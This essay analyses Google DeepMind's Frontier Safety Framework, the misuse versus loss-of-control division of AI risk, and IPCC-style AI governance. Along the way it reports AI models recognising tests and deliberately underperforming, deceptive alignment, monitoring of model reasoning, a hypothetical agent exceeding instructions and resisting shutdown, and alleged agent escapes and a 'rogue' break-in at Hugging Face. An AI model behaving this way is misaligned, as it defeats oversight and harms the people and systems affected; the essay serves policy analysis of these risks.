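| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Case by case |
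| Acceleration of AI research | Critical | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, in actual use | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

The misuse levels depend on how much a model adds to what people could do without generative AI. The two critical levels for AI research, however, do not describe a particular kind of harm. Google reasons that a model that speeds up AI research could leave society less time to adapt, and could let whoever stole it build something more dangerous. It expects such a model to increase misuse, misalignment and structural risks together.

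Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and tests later versions again if their abilities have grown significantly. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level because a model could reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google may also raise the threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level.

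Once a model reaches a critical level, Google must develop safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must agree before Google releases the model. For the levels concerning AI research and misalignment, Google also needs this approval for high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating research, because a misaligned model could do damage there without ever reaching a customer. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model were reaching a critical level and the company lacked appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching".

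The rules leave Google considerable discretion. It does not put a number on acceptable risk, and it concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It may skip the full assessment for small releases to trusted testers if the governance body accepts the risk. It may also release the weights of a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

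Another provision lets Google conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. This may well be true of any single release, since someone looking for help with an attack would use the rival's model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Shah and colleagues themselves warn of a "race to the bottom on safety" and want developers to agree on common standards to prevent it.

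### How the framework has changed

Google has changed its approach to loss of control in every version of its Frontier Safety Framework, while biology and cyberattacks have been listed as misuse risks since the first. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* set critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The second version, announced by Google DeepMind (2025), no longer treated autonomy as a separate area. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, the lab had divided its approach between misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

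| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First critical levels, in four areas |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security for each critical level; a more consistent procedure for safeguards at release; an approach to deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A critical level for harmful manipulation; more on misalignment; safety cases for large internal deployments as well as public releases |
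| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked levels; misalignment and AI research merged into one area; security level 2+ for misuse; a section on governance |

The third version drew attention for its treatment of both risks. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) focused on loss of control in its headline but also covered the new level for manipulation, which DeepMind had begun to test in studies with human participants. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) still had separate levels for AI research and misalignment, and its approach to misalignment was exploratory.

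Version 3.1 introduced a formal procedure for misalignment. When a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including from the model's use inside the company. If that risk is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and the higher security standard, but called the new governance section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. The governance section is a single paragraph in which Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming who makes the final decision.

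### A worked example: Gemini 4 Argon

Google's tests had shown rising cyber ability well before Gemini 4. In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, as ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* recorded. Under the framework, this result called for a closer look at the model and a response plan, but not a safety case. In July, King told Axios that no model had yet reached the point where the company would have to hold back a launch.

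Gemini 4 Argon followed on 30 September. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google at first gave the model only to a select group of cyber defenders, through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reported that these users received a version without the usual guardrails. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals around the world use.

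The hospital case shows why Google released the model in this order. Someone who finds such a flaw can repair it or exploit it, so releasing the model to defenders early gives them time to fix flaws. The early release also applies two safeguards from the 2025 research plan, restricting access to vetted users and strengthening society's defences. But the defenders' version lacked guardrails, so its safety depended much more on Google choosing these users well and on the users keeping their accounts secure.

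Google tested for misuse in all three areas of the framework. For each area, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes how people might do harm, assesses the model against the critical level, and covers testing by independent outsiders. Google then tested its safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm, including how well they resisted attempts to bypass them.

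The biology tests also checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. This matters for misuse as well as loss of control, because if a model can hide what it knows about pathogens, a low score does not show that it could not help a terrorist. Hassabis had asked for deception tests in 2024 for the same reason.

For loss of control, Google assessed Argon against the critical levels for AI research and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. It also checked the model for specification gaming, cheating and overreach. The report's main findings on AI research were that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but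 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

A model reaches the acceleration level only if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than before. By Google's account, Argon had not done this, so it had not reached that level. The automation level would require a model to replace a whole team of researchers, which does not fit with so much human involvement.

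The evidence for this comes largely from the company's own records. In the framework, Google defends using such evidence by arguing that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is a good guide to what a model can do. That is sensible, but relying on internal records makes the result hard for anyone else to check. Kavukcuoglu sounded less cautious in late November, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. His statement and the report's finding can both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it much faster than its earlier trend, and he was speaking several weeks after the report.

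On 13 October, Google published the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Dragan and Popa had also worked on the 2025 research plan. Fifteen days later, in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a newer model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. An assessment of Google's most capable model can thus be about an older, weaker model within weeks. Google DeepMind publishes model cards, which briefly describe each model and its tests. Its list of cards had an entry from 5 November but none for Carbon. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had earlier been late with the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

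### Does Google treat the two risks equally?

Google has three critical levels for misuse and two for AI research, but a model can reach either research level without being misaligned, and a model that deceives its developers might reach neither. The only level about a model escaping oversight is the tracked one for stealth and situational awareness. Google reserves tracked levels for less than severe harm, yet this one applies when Google cannot rule out a model "significantly undermining human control".

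Google explains this by treating misalignment risk as beginning when models are capable of stealth and situational awareness. It expects the risk to become severe only when models can also greatly speed up AI research. That second condition is plausible for a model that tries to make its successors share its aims, or to build something more powerful. It is less convincing for a model that already runs important systems, because such a model could do severe harm without any ability to do AI research.

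The tests for misuse are generally more mature than those for loss of control. Google has had critical levels for biology and cyberattacks since 2024, and testers can compare a model's performance with tasks that real attackers would have to carry out. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems successfully scheming against their developers. Manipulation is the main exception among the misuse risks, and Google calls research on severe harm from it "nascent".

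But the gap has narrowed quickly. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) listed four main areas of risk and added only an exploratory approach to misalignment. Eleven months later, Google's report on Argon had a full "Loss of Control" chapter of at least 30 pages, compared with 42 pages for the assessment of misuse and its safeguards. Each of the three misuse areas has a section on independent testing, but the part of the loss-of-control chapter that assesses Argon against the framework's levels does not. The report also has a general section on outside testers.

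Google's commitments on loss of control are stronger in some ways. They cover high-risk use inside the company, whereas the misuse safeguards are required only for external releases. The recommended security is also higher for AI research than for any kind of misuse. But Google can accept a model at the tracked misalignment level without further safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful inclinations, and that judgment depends on the less mature tests. Google may also continue developing a model that reaches a level for either risk, as long as it considers the model's weights secure enough.

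Google's strongest security recommendation, level 4, is for a model that could automate a whole team's AI research, because someone who stole it might quickly build systems far too powerful for others to defend against. But Google adds that the entire frontier AI field must adopt this level, and it has no means of making its competitors do so. It also expects its safeguards in general to protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

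## Do two categories cover the dangers?

Misuse and loss of control cover most of the ways an AI system could directly cause a disaster. They leave out harm that builds up from many lawful decisions, such as companies replacing staff with AI, and they do little to explain why a developer would take risks. Hassabis has spoken about both subjects, but he treats economic upheaval as a question for later and the race between labs as something that makes his two risks worse.

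### The case for the pairing

Hassabis told Fry in 2024 that the two risks need different solutions. One can build on that remark to argue that two categories cover every harm involving AI, because each harm is either intended or unintended. On this argument, the cause of an intended harm is a person's intention, and the remedy is to keep dangerous abilities out of that person's reach or to catch them. The cause of an unintended harm is the AI system, and the remedy is to build it better, test it, and keep the means to stop it.

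The pairing also corrects a common misunderstanding. In a comment on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* by Krueger (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that people new to the subject tend to assume an AI catastrophe requires somebody who wants one, and that some still assume this after he has explained 25 times that he means something else. A separate category for harm that nobody wanted is useful to these people, whether or not the two categories cover every danger.

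The weak step in the argument is the inference that if harm is unintended, the AI system must be its cause. Suppose a hundred companies in one region each buy an AI system that does exactly what it should, and each lays off its bookkeepers. No one meant to hurt the region, and the systems are all under control. The argument works only if serious unintended harm always comes through a system that its developers and users cannot readily stop, which critics of the two-part division deny.

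### What lies behind the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made an influential version of the criticism in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on the website Lawfare. Hassabis's colleagues know the objection well. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford when the article appeared, later moved to DeepMind, where he has led work on the safety and governance of frontier AI. The lab's 2025 research plan includes structural risk among its four categories.

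Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about a slightly different pair of risks, misuse and accidents. Their "accidents" include any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, even harm from a car that misreads the road and stops a second later. This category is broader than loss of control, so a danger that falls outside their pair will usually fall outside Hassabis's too.

They object that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than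 competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

Another of their examples involves no malfunction. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with the railways of 1914. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

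They treat a cause as structural if changing one person's behaviour would make little difference, which is much the same test as the one in DeepMind's plan. After an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

The two AI examples support different conclusions. The Uber crash was an accident, so any list of dangers that includes accidents would cover it. But calling it an accident led people to inspect the cameras when they should have been asking about the brake. If the nuclear example is realistic, such a war would fit neither category. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that the example's plausibility "remains to be seen", and historians still argue about the railways. The Uber crash is better documented, and it supports the milder conclusion that the two categories can be a poor guide to remedies.

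Structure is also an awkward third category, because incentives contribute to nearly every accident and many crimes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call it a "perspective" and want it to complement the other two, which seems right. Asking how structure contributes to each risk is more useful than treating it as a category for risks that fit neither of the others.

### How other experts divide the risks

Two widely read surveys nevertheless add other categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into three groups and covers more than catastrophes.

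| Classification | Heading for misuse | Heading for loss of control | Further headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Misuse | Loss of control | None |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accidents | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | AI race; organisational risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions, which also include unreliable systems | Systemic risks, to jobs and to human autonomy |

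Both surveys include Hassabis's two risks, so the disagreement is only about what else belongs on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, and rogue AI has a cause within the system itself. An AI race has an environmental cause, because competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in no one's best interest. Organisational risks are accidents that happen when an organisation with a weak safety culture handles complex technology, as in the Challenger space shuttle disaster. A lab might let a model leak, ignore its own staff's warnings, or mistake progress in capability for progress in safety.

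The argument for the two categories is that different causes need different remedies, and by that standard an AI race arguably deserves its own category. To deal with it, Hendrycks and colleagues propose regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. A lab cannot achieve any of these by vetting its users or improving its training methods.

But their own examples of how the risks interact mostly end in one of Hassabis's two risks, misuse or loss of control. In one, a company in a hurry spends too little on security, a model leaks, and someone with bad intentions uses it. In another, a race and poor safety practice lead a lab to release a powerful system that people cannot control. This is a reason to see the race as a cause of the two risks rather than a third risk. Bengio and colleagues take roughly that view, and discuss the pressure to put speed before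 safety as an obstacle to managing risk.

Their systemic risks are harder to fit under the two headings. They define these as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. One clinical study they cite found that three months after a clinic introduced AI support, its clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. The harm came from clinicians relying on a useful tool. No one had misused the AI, and it need not have malfunctioned for this to happen.

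Such effects can also make loss of control more likely, since people who have stopped checking an AI system's work will be slow to notice when it goes wrong. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct mistaken AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The evidence on jobs is weaker. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on total employment, though others found falling demand for younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. All these findings are about older systems than companies use now.

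### Losing influence without a villain or a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future without either deliberate misuse or misaligned systems suddenly seizing power. They observe that discussion of AI risk concentrates on these two dangers, which are close to Hassabis's list.

They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that institutions need people. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of US economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. Companies have to pay workers, who spend the money, so other companies have to make what those workers want.

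If AI did most of the work, this arrangement would weaken. Workers would earn less and so matter less as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Competition would keep the process going, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not. The winners could also use their wealth to influence policy, weakening the state's ability to protect everyone else.

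Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher result. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions, and growth has less and less to do with what people want. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Each system might still do exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

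The argument depends on AI replacing people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The political step is also open to doubt. People would presumably lose their wages before their votes stopped counting, so they could still vote for taxes and redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic pressure would by then be changing politics and culture as well. That may be right, but it depends on which process would be faster, and nobody can yet measure the speed of either. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related possibility, that individual losses of autonomy could add up to harm across society, and call it "highly speculative".

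Calling this process a slow loss of control would keep the two categories, but the loss-of-control category would no longer have one kind of cause or one kind of remedy, which was the reason for having categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the process "gradual loss of control" and classifies it as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. The paper also concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Sandboxes, deception tests and off-switches would not help much, since no particular system is faulty.

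### Four borderline cases

When a criminal's AI agent goes beyond its instructions, the incident involves both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a thief tells an agent to steal one company's customer records, but the agent also breaks into a hospital's network and keeps going after he tries to stop it. The theft is misuse, and the attack on the hospital is loss of control because neither the thief nor the developer intended it.

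Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Krueger's post, would count some mixed cases only as accidents. He argued that if a would-be dictator cannot make his AI obey him, it does not matter what he wanted to do with it. This describes the outcome fairly but is less useful for prevention, since keeping the AI away from him would have prevented the accident whatever he wanted. People have already tried something like this. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a month after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, someone turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT with instructions to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but was not capable of much else.

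A stolen model is a case of misuse once the thieves use it to do harm. The theft itself is an ordinary crime, and the model may have worked as intended. The developer can no longer vet or monitor users, the usual remedies for misuse, just as it can't with an open-weight model. It has to prevent the theft instead, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues list stolen models under organisational risks. A model that copied itself out of the lab without anyone's help would be a case of loss of control, although many of the same security measures would apply.

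A government or company that uses AI to seize power is also misusing it. Hassabis's description of misuse allows for this, since it includes rogue nations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats such a seizure of power as a separate catastrophic risk, because whoever controlled a perfectly obedient AGI might be able to dominate the world with it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this "top-down" misuse from "bottom-up" misuse by ordinary citizens.

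The remedies conflict, because keeping powerful AI in the hands of a trusted few makes bottom-up misuse harder but a seizure of power easier. Someone who hears "misuse" and thinks of terrorists will want to restrict access, and may not ask who would restrain those who keep it. It is also unclear whether "misuse" applies when the people in charge mean well. A government might introduce AI censorship to correct falsehoods and only later use it to suppress criticism. Its officials would probably not accept that either use was misuse.

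When a lab releases a model too early because a rival has done so, the release is at first neither misuse nor loss of control, since the lab does not want to hurt anyone and the model is still under control. A criminal may later misuse the model, or it may escape control, and the hurried release makes both more likely. The Uber case involved the same problem. Google's own framework, in its provision on rivals' models, leaves room for justifying a release by what a rival has done.

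The two categories cover three of the four cases, though in two of those the usual remedy for misuse would be useless or might do harm. They do not cover the fourth, in which a company like Google makes an ordinary decision.

### What Hassabis does with the dangers he leaves out

Hassabis has criticised the race. At Stanford in June 2026 he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top AI labs, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and called for "smart regulation" that could keep pace with the technology. A month later he proposed a US body that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. This proposal addresses a structural problem, because a lab that slowed down alone might only lose its place to a less careful one.

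He therefore treats the race as a condition that worsens his two risks, and his remedies address more than those two risks. This is defensible, because a race often does its damage through misuse or loss of control. But calling the race a "condition" can obscure the fact that each lab helps to create it. *Against racing to AGI* points out that an actor's own behaviour influences how likely its adversary is to race. The same presumably applies to Google, whose releases add to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

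He treats economic upheaval differently. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that even if people solve the hard technical challenges, "there will be further complex economic and philosophical questions to tackle". He asked what new economic models would help everyone thrive once scarcity had ended, and what would then give people meaning and purpose (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). He takes these questions seriously, and by October he was saying that the public was unprepared for them.

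But he presents them as what remains after the dangerous part, and he assumes abundance. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this order is wrong, because people would start to lose their bargaining power while engineers were still working on the technical challenges. By the time anyone addressed the economic questions, most people might have little influence over the answers. The delay is a problem even if disempowerment isn't permanent, since a worker who loses her job in 2028 needs help then, whether or not AGI later makes everything cheap.

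### Where the pairing places the danger

A more pointed criticism is that the two categories locate the danger in outsiders and future machines rather than in the companies that build AI. In both, the developer appears mainly as the one trying to prevent the harm.

Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly argued that the word "accident" absolves the people who research, develop and deploy AI of responsibility for what happens. "They should have known better", he wrote, and added that some of them almost certainly did. The same objection could be made to "loss of control", because it describes what happened to the developer rather than what the developer did.

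Rohin Shah, lead author of DeepMind's 2025 research plan, disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that people called the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blamed Boeing. He thought "structural" did more to dilute blame, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger accepted that this was a good point, but still worried that without a structural account, people would think developers only had to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Each is right about the word he objects to, since a lab that wanted to avoid blame could call its model's escape an "accident" or describe the pressure of competition as "structural".

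Hassabis has an answer to at least part of the charge. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported in July 2026 that he had emphasised that risks would come from the major labs' more powerful future proprietary models as well as from open-source ones. Those labs include his own, and he was also proposing that an outside body test their models, which suggests he did not think the danger lay only with outsiders.

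The remark does less to answer the rest of the charge. It concerns future models, not how labs behave now, though it is Axios's paraphrase and the exact wording may not be his. His most alarming forecast in the same interview was that within 18 months open-source models could have dangerous cyber abilities, and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats, beyond any government's control. In Dublin three months later, he came closer to addressing developers' own conduct when he included companies among those who had to do more about security.

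California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been much more direct. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the July break-ins. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reported Bonta's claim that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the attack on Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times, according to Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has yet tested these allegations.

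In Hassabis's terms, the Hugging Face attack was an early case of loss of control, and in Bonta's it was a company's failure to take proper care. Both descriptions can be true, but the first is a reason to build better sandboxes, while the second is a reason to make developers pay for the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended making developers pay in 2023, arguing that they are often in the best position to prevent the damage.

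## Does his comparison of AI with climate change hold?

The comparison is a good warning about slow governments but a weaker guide to what institutions they should build. Scientific panels on AI already exist, and they work faster than the climate panel Hassabis took as his model. However, they depend on AI companies for much of their evidence, and no government has to act on their findings. Hassabis cited the world's record on climate change in 2023 as a reason to hurry and in 2025 as a reason to doubt that countries would cooperate.

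### From a call to act to a reason for doubt

Hassabis made the comparison in an interview with the Guardian in October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park. He wanted governments to treat AI's dangers "as seriously as other major global challenges", and named climate change as an example, according to DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023). Governments had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change, he said, "and we're living with the consequences of that now".

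He thought oversight of AI could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and that equivalents of CERN and the IAEA might follow. But he cautioned that none of these models was "directly applicable" to AI. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* noted that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, who was by then running another AI company, had also recently called for an IPCC for AI.

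Sixteen months later, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the communique of the AI summit in Paris. In *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, Hassabis told Axios that rules for AI only work if most nations agree to them, which seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He added, "Just look at climate. There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well." President Trump had ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement three weeks before the summit. Hassabis still insisted that the rules had to be international, but he had no specific plan for achieving that.

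In both interviews he pointed to countries' slow response to climate change. In 2023 he treated it as a mistake they could avoid repeating, and in 2025 as evidence of how they would probably behave. By July 2026 he was proposing a watchdog led by the United States, which would not have to wait for a global agreement. He has not given up on such an agreement, though. Sina (新浪网) headlined his post of 1 December 2026 as a call for the world to manage AI's risks jointly.

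His comparison contains three claims: that the risks are similarly serious, that delay is harmful, and that similar institutions would help. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Are the risks of similar gravity?

Hassabis asked people to take AI as seriously as climate change, which is not quite the same as calling it equally dangerous. Some coverage blurred this distinction. In *Google UK's Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat*, Das (2023) reported that Hassabis considered AI almost as dangerous as climate change, and the headline omitted "almost". His request is easier to defend, because a risk of unknown size can deserve a government's full attention if the worst outcome is bad enough.

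Nobody can yet show that the risk from AI is similar in size to the risk from climate change. Climate scientists broadly agree on how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The IPCC's latest assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. A government can use such numbers to estimate how much land will flood or how far harvests will fall. AI researchers have no comparable way to estimate the probability of a disaster from a model's test scores.

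In its first report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it did not estimate how likely this was. The harms it could document were smaller but serious, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, help with cyberattacks, and several deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced whatever their users already believed. Climate change already does far more damage, so the case for treating the risks as equal depends almost entirely on what AI may do later.

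Climate change builds up over decades, whereas an AI system that escaped control might do its worst damage before anyone had organised a response. In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those are probably better comparisons for a sudden catastrophe, while climate change is closer to the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

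### Is delay as costly?

Scientists can calculate how much delay worsens climate change. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so every year without cuts adds to a total that is very hard to reduce. Releasing open-weight models is partly similar, since nobody can recall them once they are public. Dependence on AI may be similar too, because a hospital that has reorganised its work around AI agents will find it hard to go back.

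But governments that wait also learn something. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The UN panel uses the same term but stresses only the danger of being too late. Hassabis has argued both sides. In 2023 he said the world could not afford to delay, and in October 2026 he reportedly said it was a mistake to regulate something people did not yet understand.

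His argument against delay is therefore strongest for measures that will be useful however the evidence turns out, such as independent testing and a duty to report accidents. It is weaker for detailed rules about particular kinds of model, which may be out of date by the time they take effect.

### Twenty-seven years from the IPCC to Paris

The United Nations' weather and environment agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and in 1992 governments agreed on a climate change convention that set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. It took until the Paris Agreement of 2015, 27 years after the IPCC began, for nearly every country to promise to limit its emissions, and each chose its own target. By then, annual global carbon dioxide emissions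 from fossil fuels were over 50% higher than in 1988.

If AI diplomacy began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and moved at the speed of climate diplomacy, its equivalent of the Paris Agreement would come in late 2050. Hassabis expects AGI much sooner. In his July 2026 essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, he wrote that it was "probably only a few short years away", and in October he put it at two or three years. On that forecast, AGI would arrive in late 2028 or 2029, five or six years after Bletchley. Five or six years after 1988, climate diplomats had one full scientific assessment and a treaty without binding limits.

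This calculation depends on his forecast. It also compares the time governments took to respond to climate change with the time left before AGI arrives. The two are comparable only if the rules for AI must be in place before AGI arrives, as Hassabis thinks they must.

Scientists needed only two of the 27 years in the climate timeline to produce their first assessment. Most of the rest went on negotiations and on persuading governments to do things that would cost them money. A scientific panel for AI can therefore be fast and still leave the slowest part of the work undone.

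### How the IPCC works, and what AI has instead

The IPCC summarises published research and does none of its own. Hundreds of scientists, whom it does not pay, read the studies and write reports on what researchers know about the climate, the effects of warming, and the ways to limit it. The reports do not recommend policies. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Representatives of the IPCC's 195 member governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they all accept the wording.

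This last step is slow and can weaken the text, but a government cannot easily dismiss a summary it has approved. The two AI bodies that most resemble the IPCC have given up that advantage for speed and independence.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 1988 | November 2023 | August 2025 |
| Authors | Hundreds of unpaid scientists | A team of over 30, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 members |
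| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members in the General Assembly |
| Rhythm | Five to seven years | Yearly, with updates in between | Yearly, with briefs on urgent subjects |
| Status in late 2026 | Working on its seventh assessment | Second report published in February | Preliminary report in July, first brief in September, first full report due in 2027 |

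The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley summit and chose Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. An interim version appeared within six months and the first full report in January 2025. Two updates followed later that year. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management.

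Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable models. They dropped bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, including China and the European Union, advised them. The United States declined to back the report.

The UN's panel imitates the IPCC more openly. It "aims to be to AI" what the IPCC is to global warming, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The UN chose its members from over 2,600 applicants and allowed no more than two from any country. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* explains that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. It presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all UN members that also has no power to regulate. The forum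 was due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027.

The panel may study only non-military uses of AI. That is a significant gap for anyone who shares Hassabis's worry about misuse by rogue nations, because a state's most dangerous uses of AI are likely to be military.

The UN panel has already shown that it can work quickly, publishing a brief on the Hugging Face break-in two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", he said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel did not predict a severe loss of control,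 but it did not find that uncertainty reassuring.

By then, the February edition of Bengio's other report was out of date on what AI agents could do outside a laboratory.

### Why an IPCC for AI has a harder job

Climate scientists measure the climate independently of oil companies, using thermometers, satellites and ice cores. People who assess AI have much less independence. The UN panel found that the companies being evaluated largely design the methods for testing safety, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

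An AI model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, a problem climate scientists do not face when they measure a glacier. Results go out of date quickly as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, which is less than a third of an IPCC assessment cycle.

AI should be easier to manage than climate change in one respect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while almost everybody emits greenhouse gases. The panel reported that in 2025 the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models, and that the United States and China together had 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. An agreement among a few companies and two governments would cover most of the danger, at least until others caught up.

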